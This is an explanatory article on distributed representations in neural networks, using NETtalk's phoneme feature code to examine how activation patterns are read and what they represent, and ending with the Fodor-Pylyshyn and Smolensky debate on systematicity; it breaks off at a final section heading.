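# Reading content from distributed representations: NETtalk's phoneme code and what activation patterns show

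## Units, patterns and the question of content

An artificial neural network is made of many small units that compute at the same time, and its internal workings are long lists of numbers. In a distributed representation, one thing, such as a word, a face or a speech sound, corresponds to a pattern across many of these numbers, and each number is also part of the patterns for other things. Researchers can record every number exactly, but it is much harder to say what a given pattern stands for, or whether it stands for anything.

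The problem became pressing in the 1980s, when new training methods revived connectionism, the study of cognition through networks of this kind. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described NETtalk, a small network that learned to turn English spelling into phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. They designed its output code, but the code in its middle layer developed during training, so they had to interpret it afterwards.

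### Units, layers and training

A unit is one element of a network, and its activation is a single number, usually between 0 and 1. Other units send their activations to it over connections, and each connection has a weight, which may be positive or negative. To find the receiving unit's activation, multiply each incoming activation by its weight, add up the products, and pass the total through an activation function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes two common ones: a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs smoothly between the same limits. If E is the weighted sum, the usual sigmoid is

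activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

If three units with activations 1, 0 and 0.5 connect to another unit through weights of 2, 3 and −1, that unit's summed input is 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The sigmoid turns this into an activation of about 0.82. A sum of 0 would give 0.5, and a sum of −1.5 would give about 0.18.

Units come in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the result, and any layer between them is a hidden layer. Some tasks require a hidden layer. For example, a network with only input and output units cannot compute "p or q but not both", whatever its weights. The activations of all the units in a layer for one input make up an activation pattern. The pattern can be treated as a vector, which is a point in a state space with one axis per unit. The state space of a two-unit layer is a square, and that of a fifty-unit layer has fifty dimensions. Two patterns are alike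 to the extent that their points are close together.

Networks have too many weights to set by hand, often thousands, so researchers train them, most often by backpropagation. They start with random weights and a set of examples that pair inputs with the desired outputs. The training program runs an input forward through the layers and compares the result with the target. It then works backwards from the output layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce it. After many thousands of these steps, the errors may become small, even for inputs outside the training set. The examples specify targets only for the output layer, so the hidden units develop whatever code happens to reduce the error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, this training naturally produces distributed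 codes in hidden layers rather than single units that stand for single things.

### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent four items in a network is to give each its own unit. This is called a local code. Two units are enough if the items share them.

| Item | Local code, four units | Distributed code, two units |
|---|---|---|
| chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 |
| gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |
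| onion | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 |
| leek | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 |

An observer can identify the item from one active unit in the local code, but needs to know the state of both units in the distributed code, because the left unit is on for either ape and the right unit is on for chimpanzees and onions.

*Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that became a standard statement of the idea, uses the word "microfeature" for what a single unit of a distributed code stands for, which is a property finer than the whole item. The left unit in the table has an obvious microfeature, being an ape. The right unit has none that English has a word for. It still helps distinguish the items, and a designer who drew up the table would have no trouble with it. Someone who found the same two units in a trained network, without the table, could spend a long time looking for a property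 that chimpanzees and onions share.

Whether a code counts as local also depends on which items we consider. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network whose input units stand for "has hooves", "swims" and "has fangs". The network represents an animal as a pattern over several units, so its code for animals is distributed, while its code for hooves and fangs is local.

### Why spread a code, and what it costs

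Economy is the plainest reason. With n on/off units a local code covers n items, whereas the same units have 2^n possible patterns. Hinton and colleagues add a less obvious argument about accuracy. Take a dot that can lie anywhere on a plane, and n units, each of which switches on when the dot is inside its own zone. If the zones are small and do not overlap, only one unit is on at a time, and the accuracy of the code along a line grows only with the square root of n. Now let the zones be large circles, scattered at random and overlapping. The dot falls in many of them at once, and the pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of any circle. A straight path crosses every circle whose centre lies within one radius r of it, so the number of distinct patterns along the path grows with n × r. For a feature with k dimensions the rule becomes

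accuracy ∝ n · r^(k−1)

and in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. Each unit narrows down the position less than before, but the combination narrows it down far more. Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding. It works only while the dots are sparse, and only if neighbouring dots should have similar effects on the rest of the network.

That last condition also gives another advantage, generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights on the connections from the units active for chimpanzees, and because gorillas share some of those units, the network will tend to treat gorillas as liking onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training corrects the weights from the units that all apes share, and the network comes to associate liking onions with the units that distinguish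 chimpanzees. In a local code, a change to the chimpanzee unit doesn't affect the gorilla unit, so the designer has to add another mechanism for generalisation.

Generalisation looks like a handicap where similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as with the spelling of short words and their meanings. Hinton and colleagues show that the handicap is smaller than it seems. In their scheme each unit of the middle layer responds to a whole set of words, and a feature of meaning switches on only if every active middle unit supports it. A wrong feature gets through with probability

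f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

where p is the share of words that have the feature, w the number of words in each unit's set, and u the number of middle units active for one word. With p = 0.01, w = 20 and u = 10, f comes to about 2.5 in a hundred million, although the layer has half as many units as there are words. With p = 0.1 it rises to nearly a quarter, so the scheme depends on features of meaning being rare.

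They also built a small version, with 20 middle units and 20 three-letter words whose meanings they chose at random, to test how well it tolerated damage. The trained network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. When they removed one middle unit, the error rate typically rose a little for several words, and no single word was lost. The network failed in 140 of 10,000 such tests, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word. They compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient may read PEACH as "apricot". In another test they added random noise to the weights, which cut performance from 99.3% to 64.3%. They then retrained the network on only some of the words, and its performance on the others improved too. The network is a toy, and the percentages would not carry over to other networks, but we would expect damage and recovery to spread across words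 in this way if every weight helps to store many words.

A distributed code can become ambiguous when two items are active together. If gorilla (1 0) and onion (0 1) are both active in the table's code, the units show 1 1, the pattern for a chimpanzee. The local code would show 0 1 1 0, which is unambiguous. Hinton and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the binding problem, for a code that has one group of units for horizontal position and another for vertical. Two dots activate two units in each group, and the pattern doesn't show which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. One remedy is to use a separate group of units for each role. To represent "chimpanzees like onions", the network would activate chimpanzee in the group for whoever does the liking and onion in the group for what they like. This takes more units, and the network can still hold only a limited number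 of such facts active at once.

### Correlation, use and representation

Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the state that carries the content, such as ink on a map or activations in a layer. The content is what that state represents, which determines what would make it correct or mistaken. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites the philosopher Williams's complaint that interpretability researchers confuse the two when they speak of "features", which may mean either something in the network or the property it represents. Distributed codes make even the vehicle hard to identify. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes it to be the whole set of activation patterns that a network produces over the inputs of a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Shea's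 proposal that content belongs to the regions of state space where patterns cluster, not to individual activations.

Suppose a network sorts photographs, and a certain hidden pattern appears whenever a photograph shows a face. An observer might claim that the pattern correlates with faces, that the network uses this correlation to sort the photographs, or that the pattern represents a face and is therefore wrong when it appears for something else. Machine learning researchers ordinarily call any intermediate activation a "representation", as Harding points out, which hides the differences between these claims. Harding's criteria for representing a property are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, which correspond in order to the three claims.

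Correlation is the cheapest of these to establish. The standard measure is mutual information,

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise at finding out its value, and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that the measure is symmetric: if smoke carries information about fire, fire carries just as much about smoke. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) uses the same example to argue that indicating is not yet representing. In a network the correlations are also plentiful, since a hidden pattern is a function of the input and will vary with a great many of its properties. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the case of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell's activity correlates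 with edges in the image, with the boundaries of objects and with bits of texture, and the correlation alone gives no reason to prefer one of these as its content.

Claiming that a network uses the information in a pattern is a claim about the pattern's effects downstream. A pattern may carry information that an investigator can easily extract but that no later part of the network draws on. Showing that the pattern has some effect is not enough either. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto whose owner can only soak up spilled milk with it. The map has an effect, but the layout of the streets plays no part in it. Evidence of use therefore has to show that changing the pattern changes behaviour in a way that fits the proposed content. Baker and colleagues cite experiments on area MT, a part of the monkey brain whose activity varies with the direction of visible motion. Interfering with that activity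 altered the animals' judgments of which way a field of dots was moving.

Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls the snap at prey, but Baker and colleagues report that researchers still dispute what the response represents. The problem is most acute when explaining errors. People often see faces in electrical sockets, and Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds identically to both. Its activity correlates perfectly with "face or socket", and if that is what it represents, it is never wrong. To say that the area mistakes a socket for a face, one needs a reason to think that it represents faces and responds to sockets only by accident. An obvious candidate is that its function is to find other people, but theories of content disagree about what gives a state such a function.

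Harding wants to keep the possibility of error because researchers appeal to it when they explain failures. In one invented example, the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state in BERT can be wrong about a part of speech. Yetman offers different conditions, which are sufficient though perhaps not necessary: the state carries information, the system can exploit it, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. None of them mentions error. Yetman also objects to tying representation to success, since a person who always holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map. The objection is fair, but it concerns the misuse of an accurate map. The claim that a pattern represents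 something implies that the pattern itself can be wrong, as a map is when it shows a street in the wrong place.

Evidence that a pattern in a network represents a vowel, a face or a part of speech may support one or more of three claims: that the pattern correlates with the property, that the network uses the correlation, or that the pattern is about the property and could misrepresent it.

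## How NETtalk writes a phoneme as a set of features

Sejnowski and Rosenberg assigned a meaning to each unit in NETtalk's output layer before training and listed these meanings in an appendix to their paper. The layer is a distributed code, and the list lets us follow each step from a pattern of activations to a speech sound and see how much of the conversion happens outside the network.

### One letter through the network

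The input is a window of seven characters, and the task is to produce the phoneme for the middle one. For the c in "a cat", the window holds a word boundary, a, another boundary, c, a, t and a final boundary. Each of the seven positions has its own group of 29 input units, 26 for letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries. Each group uses a local code, in which one unit is on for the character in that position. Seven of the 203 input units therefore have an activation of 1, and the other 196 have an activation of 0.

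Every input unit connects to each of the 80 hidden units. Since all but seven inputs are zero, the summed input to a hidden unit is the total of seven weights plus a threshold, a constant that training adjusts like a weight. The sigmoid turns this sum into an activation. A second set of weights connects the hidden units to 26 output units. Twenty-one of these represent features of the sound or punctuation, and five represent stress and syllable boundaries.

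For the c in "cat", the correct phoneme is /k/, so the target pattern has two feature units on, "velar" (made with the back of the tongue against the soft palate) and "stop" (made by completely blocking the flow of air). One stress unit is also on, to mark a consonant that comes before the vowel of its syllable. The target for the remaining 23 units is 0. The window then moves one letter to the right, and the network starts again on the a.

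The network has 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 18,320 connections. Adding one threshold for each of the 309 units gives the 18,629 weights that Sejnowski and Rosenberg report.

The input includes six neighbouring letters because the sound of an English letter depends on the letters around it. The letter c sounds different in "cat" and "city", as does the a in "gave" and "have". Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose a window of seven letters partly because Lucassen and Mercer had measured how much each neighbour contributes and found that nearby letters matter a good deal, and partly because their computer could train a network of that size in a few days. Widening the window to eleven letters raised accuracy after 55 passes through the training words from 95% to 97.5%. The pronunciation of "read" depends on grammar, so no window limited to a single word can determine it.

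The set-up also requires exactly one phoneme per letter, but English letters and phonemes often don't match one to one. "Phone" has five letters and three phonemes, so the designers aligned it as /f-on-/, where the hyphen is a special symbol, with its own code, for letters that add no sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg describe the compromises this required in the *NetTalk Corpus* (1988), the data file that they later released. In "eighth", no letter was free to carry the /t/, so they left it out. Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri counted the symbols in 1,000 words that they drew at random from the same dictionary. By their counts, in *A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping*, the hyphen is the right answer for about one letter in seven.

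### The feature table

A phoneme's code is the set of feature units that should be on for it. Of the 21 feature units, six represent a position in the mouth, three represent the height of the tongue in a vowel, and eight represent the type of sound (stop, nasal, fricative, affricative, glide, liquid, voiced and tensed). The last four represent silence and punctuation.

| Phoneme | As in | Units that are on |
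|---|---|---|
| /p/ | pet | labial, stop |
| /b/ | bet | labial, stop, voiced |
| /m/ | met | labial, nasal, voiced |
| /k/ | Ken | velar, stop |
| /g/ | guess | velar, stop, voiced |
| /h/ | head | glottal, glide |
| /i/ | Pete | front 1, high, tensed |
| /u/ | lute | back 2, high, tensed |

A speaker makes both /p/ and /b/ by closing the lips and releasing them. The vocal folds start vibrating earlier for /b/ than for /p/, a difference phoneticians call voicing. The appendix describes /p/ as "unvoiced", but NETtalk has no unvoiced unit. The code for /p/ is the code for /b/ with the voiced unit off, and the same change turns /g/ into /k/.

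Similar sounds therefore have similar codes, which makes some errors easier for the network to make than others. Sejnowski and Rosenberg report that it often confused the "th" of "thesis" with the "th" of "these", whose codes differ only in the voiced unit. A well-trained network seldom mistook a vowel for a consonant. Apart from one compound symbol, for the start of "one", every vowel code includes a height unit, and every consonant code instead includes a type such as stop or nasal. At least two units therefore have to be wrong to turn one into the other. But the code can't be the whole explanation, because a version of NETtalk without feature units also tended to confuse phonemes that sound alike.

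### From activations to a phoneme

The output units rarely reach exactly 0 or 1. During training the program ignored any error smaller than 0.1, so an output of 0.9 was as good as 1. To turn a pattern of intermediate values into a phoneme, Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared it with every code on their list and took the code at the smallest angle to it as the network's "best guess". If o is the vector of output activations and c is the code for a phoneme, the angle θ between them satisfies

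cos θ = (o · c) / (|o| |c|)

where o · c is the sum of the products of matching entries and |o| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The smallest angle has the largest cosine.

Suppose that the labial and stop units both stand at 0.9, the voiced unit stands at v, and the other feature units are at 0. The code for /p/ has two entries of 1 and the code for /b/ has three, so

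cos θ for /p/ = 1.8 / (√2 · √(1.62 + v²))

cos θ for /b/ = (1.8 + v) / (√3 · √(1.62 + v²))

| Voiced unit | Cosine with /p/ | Cosine with /b/ | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.973 | 0.927 | /p/ |
| 0.5 | 0.931 | 0.971 | /b/ |

The answer changes from /p/ to /b/ when v passes about 0.40. That threshold comes from the list of codes and the decision to compare angles, and nothing in the network marks it. If the list had no entry for /p/, the first pattern would count as a /b/, even with every weight and activation unchanged.

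The choice of measure can also change which phoneme is read. Sejnowski and Rosenberg report their results by angle, but they also tried Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, and found that it did slightly better. By distance, the boundary between /p/ and /b/ lies at a voiced activation of 0.5, so an activation of 0.45 gives /p/ by distance but /b/ by angle.

When the phoneme is chosen by angle, the boundary between /p/ and /b/ on the voiced unit also depends on the other units. If labial and stop both have activation a, the boundary is at a voiced activation of about 0.45a. A voiced activation of 0.3 therefore gives /p/ when labial and stop are both at 0.9, but /b/ when both are at 0.5. The voiced unit's activation alone does not determine whether the chosen phoneme is voiced.

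Sejnowski and Rosenberg describe the network as a small part of a larger system that makes decisions based on the network's output. That system also included the program that held the list of codes and DECtalk, a commercial speech synthesiser that turned the chosen phonemes into sound.

### Units with two names

Six units give the position in the mouth, but the appendix has twelve names for them, six for consonants and six for vowels.

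| Name for consonants | Name for vowels | Some phonemes that use the unit |
|---|---|---|
| labial | front 1 | /b/, /m/, /i/ |
| dental | front 2 | the "th" of "this", the vowel of "bake" |
| alveolar | central 1 | /d/, /s/, the vowel of "but" |
| palatal | central 2 | the "sh" of "shin", the vowel of "father" |
| velar | back 1 | /k/, /g/, the vowel of "book" |
| glottal | back 2 | /h/, /u/, the vowel of "boat" |

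The unit that marks /b/ as a sound made with the lips also marks the vowel of "Pete" as one made with the tongue far forward. The unit that marks /h/ as a sound made in the throat is also on for /u/. The appendix calls another shared unit "velar" in consonants and "back 1" in vowels, except that it mistakenly describes the vowel of "bought" as "velar".

The sharing isn't arbitrary, because both sets of names run from the front of the mouth to the back. The first unit can be read as always standing for the frontmost position, which is correct but vague. To tell whether the lips or the tongue are involved, one has to check whether a height unit is on, which indicates a vowel, or a unit such as stop or nasal, which indicates a consonant. Someone who had studied the first unit only on words like "bet", "met" and "pet" would have called it a lip detector, and all their observations would have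 fit that label.

The meaning of the voiced unit also depends on which other units are on. In a stop consonant, "off" means that the sound is unvoiced. But the unit is also off in the codes for ordinary vowels, which are normally voiced in speech, so it doesn't indicate whether a vowel is voiced. English has no pairs of vowels that differ in voicing, so the designers had no need to mark it. Turning the unit on changes the exact code for /p/ into the exact code for /b/, but doing the same to the code for /i/ produces a pattern that matches no phoneme's code. The nearest code is still /i/, with a cosine of 0.87.

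### Do two phonemes share a code?

Sejnowski and Rosenberg list the same three features, voiced, velar and nasal, for both /G/, the sound at the end of "sing", and /J/, the sound at the start of "gin". The description fits /G/ but can't be right for /J/, because no air passes through the nose at the start of "gin".

If the network really used these codes, its output could not distinguish /G/ from /J/. Every possible output pattern would make the same angle with both codes, so the program would have to break the tie by a fixed rule that always got one of the two phonemes wrong. More training could not help. The hidden layer might still respond differently to the two sounds, because they come from different spellings, but the difference would disappear at the output. In the sample of Dietterich and colleagues, 37 of 7,229 letters have /G/ as their phoneme and 61 have /J/, so the fixed rule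 would lower overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The row for /J/ is probably a misprint. The documentation for the *NetTalk Corpus* describes each phoneme's code as distinct but doesn't print the codes. Dietterich and colleagues, who worked with a dictionary Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave them, list the codes unit by unit. In their list, /G/ is voiced, velar and nasal, while /J/ is voiced, palatal and affricative. These features make /J/ the voiced counterpart of the "ch" in "chin", as a phonetician would expect. Among the phonemes that appear on both lists, /J/ is the only one whose features differ.

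### How accurate the network became

Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained NETtalk on two kinds of text. The first was a transcript of informal speech by a first-grade child, which was difficult because the child pronounced the same word in several ways and ran words together. The second was a pocket dictionary of 20,012 words, from which they also took the 1,000 most common as a separate set. The most common English words are among the most irregular, so this set tested whether the network could learn exceptions.

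| Training | Test | Phonemes correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 words of the child's speech, 50 passes | the same words | 95% |
| 1,024 words of the child's speech | 439 further words by the same child | 78% |
| 1,000 commonest words, no hidden units | the same words | 82% |
| 1,000 commonest words, 120 hidden units | the same words | 98% |
| 1,000 commonest words, 120 hidden units | the whole dictionary | 77% |
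| the same network, after five passes through the dictionary | the whole dictionary | 90% |

The standard network, used for the hidden-layer analysis, had 80 hidden units and reached 95% on the 1,000 most common words. A network without hidden units reached 82%, which is surprisingly high. Direct connections from letters to features can therefore handle most of the task, and the hidden layer helps with the rest, where the effect of one letter depends on another.

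The results for new words are better evidence of what the network learned than those for training words, because a network that had merely memorised 1,024 words would do badly on the next 439. The 77% slightly overstates performance on new words, since the dictionary includes the 1,000 training words, and the network had already seen the words behind the 90% score five times. The documentation for the *NetTalk Corpus* reports a cleaner test from later, unpublished work by Sejnowski. He trained a network with an eleven-letter window on 18,000 words until it got about 94% of the phonemes right, and it then scored 92% on the remaining 2,000.

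All these percentages are for single phonemes, chosen by best guess. Whole words are much harder to get right. Dietterich and colleagues trained a network with 160 hidden units on 1,000 words and tested it on 1,000 others. It got 80.8% of the phonemes and 81.3% of the stresses right, but only 13.6% of whole words. To show how small errors add up, they calculate that if each of the 26 output units were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, the full pattern would be right 77% of the time, and a seven-letter word 16% of the time. The best-guess rule reduces this effect, because a pattern with one inaccurate value may still be closest to the right code.

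### Stipulated meanings and learned codes

Suppose an investigator records the output layer over thousands of words and finds a unit that is on for /b/, /d/, /g/ and /z/ and off for /p/, /t/, /k/ and /s/. This would be a discovery in an unknown network, but in NETtalk it only confirms that training worked, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose this unit to represent voicing and backpropagation adjusted the weights until it did. If they had swapped the "voiced" and "nasal" columns of their table before training, the resulting network would have been equally good, with the roles of the two units exchanged.

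Dietterich and colleagues also used ID3, a method that builds decision trees, which here are branching sequences of yes-or-no questions about the letters in the window. They grew 26 trees, one for each output unit, from the same targets they used for their networks. The trees have no hidden units or weights, and they got 78.7% of the phonemes right, about two percentage points below the network. One tree gives the value for "voiced". Like the network's unit, it has that label because it was trained on the targets for "voiced", and we can't learn from the label how either of them arrives at its answer.

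The features don't have to be phonetic either. Dietterich and colleagues improved performance by replacing the articulatory code with an error-correcting code, a set of bit-strings that differ from one another in many bits, so that an output with a few wrong bits is still closest to the right string. Randomly generated bit-strings gave a similar improvement. In a random code, each unit is on for an arbitrary group of phonemes that has no name. A network's success at pronunciation is therefore not evidence that its output units stand for anything a phonetician would recognise.

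How well each unit does its assigned job still has to be measured. For the network with 160 hidden units, Dietterich and colleagues list the accuracy of every output unit on new words, before any comparison with the list of phonemes. The nasal unit was right for 99.9% of letters, the stop unit for 99.0% and the voiced unit for 98.3%. Of the 21 feature units, those for medium vowel height and for the palatal or central 2 position did worst, at 91.5% each. By the counts for the training words, though, the medium unit should be off for about five letters in six, so a unit that never switched on would already score roughly 83%.

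Because NETtalk's designers stipulated the output code, we can also tell when an output is wrong. If the voiced unit has an activation of 0.9 for the first letter of "pet", that is an error, because the designers' table lists /p/ as unvoiced. We need no theory of representation to say so, whereas misrepresentation is hard to establish for a frog's brain or a hidden layer. The standard of error comes from the designers' table and their training targets. The 80 hidden units developed their code during training and have no such table.

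### The version with one unit per phoneme

A second version of NETtalk is easy to confuse with the first. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, kept the seven groups of 29 input units and the 80 hidden units but replaced the 26 output units with 55, one for each phoneme or special symbol. This is a local code, so no output unit stands for a feature such as voiced or labial. Rosenberg credits the computer scientist Jerome Feldman with suggesting the change, and says it made the hidden layer easier to analyse and interpret.

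The output is easier to read in this version. Rosenberg chose the phoneme whose target had the smallest squared distance from the output pattern, and with a local code that is always the phoneme whose unit is most active. Choosing by angle would give the same phoneme, so the two measures cannot disagree as they do over a half-voiced /b/.

The more important difference is in how to interpret the hidden layer. In the standard network, the targets for /b/ and /p/ are already close, with a cosine of 0.82, while those for /b/ and /s/ share no features and have a cosine of 0. Training pushes the network towards similar outputs for /b/ and /p/, and similar hidden patterns are an easy way to produce them. If the hidden patterns for /b/ and /p/ are alike, the similarity may therefore only reflect the designers' feature table. In Rosenberg's version, the targets for any two different phonemes have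 a cosine of 0, so any grouping by voicing or tongue position in the hidden layer must come from something else, such as the spelling of the words.

The difference also matters to philosophers who use NETtalk as an example. Shea (2003) argues in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that a network's inputs and outputs both help determine the content of its states. On such a view, hidden states that feed units for voicing and tongue height could differ in content from hidden states that feed units for whole phonemes, even when both networks pronounce a word the same way.

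## What a set of active features leaves out

NETtalk produces one phoneme per letter, but some English letters stand for two sounds. The x in "sexual" is a /k/ followed by the "sh" of "shin". Sejnowski and Rosenberg represented such pairs with compound phonemes, single symbols that have their own feature codes. The code for this x has four units on: palatal, fricative, velar and affricative.

A phonetician who already knows which two sounds are meant can sort these features between them. The code for "sh" is palatal and fricative, so the velar unit must come from /k/, and the affricative unit apparently replaces the stop unit in the ordinary code for /k/. But the activations show only that four units are on. Nothing in the pattern links velar to affricative rather than fricative, or shows which sound comes first. The appendix lists the palatal fricative before the velar part, although a speaker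 makes them in the opposite order, and the order of the list has no effect on the code.

Losing the order of the two sounds does no harm in NETtalk, because the program matches the whole pattern against its list and passes on a symbol. The symbol's definition, which is outside the network, gives the order. Each code only has to differ from all the others, and some compounds' codes barely describe their sounds. The z in "Nazi" is a /t/ followed by an /s/, both alveolar, but its code is labial, dental and affricative. For ordinary letters, the sequence of output patterns gives the order of the sounds. In "ask", for example, the network produces /s/ at one step and /k/ at the next.

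### One pattern for four pairs of sounds

Suppose the designers had built every compound by switching on every unit in either sound's code. The code for /k/ is velar and stop, and the code for /s/ is alveolar and fricative, so the compound /ks/ would have all four units on. Other pairs of sounds would then have the same code.

| Pair of sounds | First sound | Second sound |
|---|---|---|
| end of "box" | velar stop | alveolar fricative |
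| end of "desk" | alveolar fricative | velar stop |
| "ch" of Scottish "loch", then /t/ | velar fricative | alveolar stop |
| /t/, then "ch" of "loch" | alveolar stop | velar fricative |

The first two rows differ only in order. The last two rows also pair the places in the mouth with different types of sound. This is the binding problem that Hinton and colleagues described for two dots on a plane. Adding activations instead of switching units on doesn't solve it, since /k/ + /s/ and /s/ + /k/ give the same sum.

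One solution is to have a unit for each combination, such as "velar stop in first position". With six places in the mouth, six types of consonant (stop, nasal, fricative, affricative, glide and liquid) and two positions, that takes 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 units, where 12 were enough for a single consonant. This is feasible for pairs of consonants, but sentences would need far too many units.

### Microfeatures are not parts

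In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made the problem central to a general attack on connectionism as a theory of the mind. They defended what they called the Classical view, on which thinking operates on symbols that combine into larger symbols, as words combine into sentences. They pointed out that both sides accept that the mind contains representations but disagree about how those representations are related. In a network, the only basic relation is that one state can cause another, while in a Classical system one symbol can also be part of another.

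They illustrate this with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form "P and Q", it writes down P. The expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", and the rule depends on that structure, so it works for any P and Q. In the connectionist machine, activity in a node labelled "A and B" excites a connected node labelled "A". Unlike its label, the first node has no part that means A, and the machine would run exactly the same way with different labels or none.

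Spreading the node's activity over many units would give it physical parts, but these need not represent anything. Microfeatures do represent something, which makes them more tempting candidates for the parts of a representation. For example, the pattern for "cup" might include a unit for "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn think that counting this feature as part of the representation of the cup confuses helping to define a term with being a part of it. The word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". The phrase "unmarried man" helps to define "bachelor" but doesn't occur inside the word, and they think "has a handle" is related to "cup" in the same way.

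They then try treating sentences as sets of features. "John loves Mary" becomes {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. The subsets of this set don't match the parts of the sentence, since {John-subject, Mary-object} is a subset but "John … Mary" is not a phrase. A worse difficulty appears when someone believes two things at once. Take "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", with the features

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}

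The same six features fit "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally", and "John hates Sally and Bill loves Mary". These four beliefs correspond to the four pairs of sounds in the table, with people and verbs replacing places and types of sound.

More specific features, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, would separate the four beliefs, but the number of primitive features would then approach the number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe, an 18-digit number. Some beliefs would still share a set of features. "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" and "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary" need the same features in a different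 arrangement. If the features themselves had internal structure, so that the system built "John-agent-of-loving-Mary" out of reusable pieces, it would be a Classical system.

They connect this with what they call systematicity. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. On the Classical view this is no surprise, because both thoughts use the same parts in different places. If each thought is a set of unrelated primitive features, a mind could have one thought without the other.

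Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can process structured symbols, since it can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which can then run a symbolic language. But in that case, they say, connectionism describes the hardware, and the theory of thought is still Classical. Their argument is convincing against bare sets of features, but it leaves open whether a pattern of activation has to be read as one.

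### Coffee, with and without a cup

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, replied that the argument works only against networks with a separate unit for each concept. He claimed that distributed patterns do have parts, which an investigator can find by subtraction. Pylyshyn himself had suggested in a 1984 debate that subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee would leave a pattern that represents coffee.

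Suppose the features of a cup with coffee include an upright container with a handle, a hot liquid, a burnt smell, a brown liquid with a flat top, a brown liquid with curved sides, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the features of an empty cup removes the container and leaves the other five. Some of these have more to do with the cup than with the coffee, which has curved sides and touches porcelain only because it is in a cup. The same kind of subtraction for a can with coffee, a tree with coffee or a man with coffee leaves a different pattern each time.

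Smolensky accepts the result. He holds that the parts of a distributed pattern are approximate, because some features, like the liquid touching the porcelain, belong to the combination and not to either part. The parts also depend on context. The symbols around a written symbol form its context without changing it, but in a network the context changes the coffee pattern itself. The coffee patterns still share a family resemblance, which he argues is enough for the rest of the network to treat them similarly.

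NETtalk's compound phonemes allow a small test of the method. Three of them contain /k/, whose code is velar and stop. Subtracting the other sound's code from the compound's code should leave something similar to the code for /k/.

| Compound | Its code | Minus | Remainder | Cosine with /k/ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of "quest" | voiced, labial, velar, affricative, stop | /w/ | velar, affricative, stop, and −1 for glide | 0.71 |
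| x in "sexual" | palatal, fricative, velar, affricative | "sh" | velar, affricative | 0.50 |
| x in "excess" | affricative, dental, alveolar | /s/ | affricative, dental, and −1 for fricative | 0 |

The first two remainders recognisably resemble /k/, and they differ from each other as the coffee patterns do. The third has nothing in common with /k/. Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose these codes by hand, so the table doesn't indicate what a network would learn. It does show that a combination can be coded so that subtracting either part's code doesn't recover the other's.

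Subtraction also can't show which pair of sounds a pattern was for, and better codes would not fix this. Taking alveolar and fricative away from the set {velar, stop, alveolar, fricative} leaves velar and stop, the code for /k/. Taking away alveolar and stop instead leaves velar and fricative, the "ch" of "loch". Both results are real consonants, so the method yields a partner for whichever part the investigator assumes is there.

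Fodor and McLaughlin (1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, objected to the dependence on context. People who can think one thought can also think a related one, and they argued that this can be explained only if the two thoughts share a part that contributes the same thing to both. If a network represents the coffee in a cup and the coffee in a can with different patterns, the two thoughts have similar parts but no shared one. Whether similar parts are enough depends on how the rest of the network responds to them. A unit whose weights pick out the features common to all the coffee patterns would respond to each of them in the same way. Resemblance between the patterns doesn't guarantee that a given network has such a unit, so this has to be shown for each network.

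### Multiplying a filler by its role

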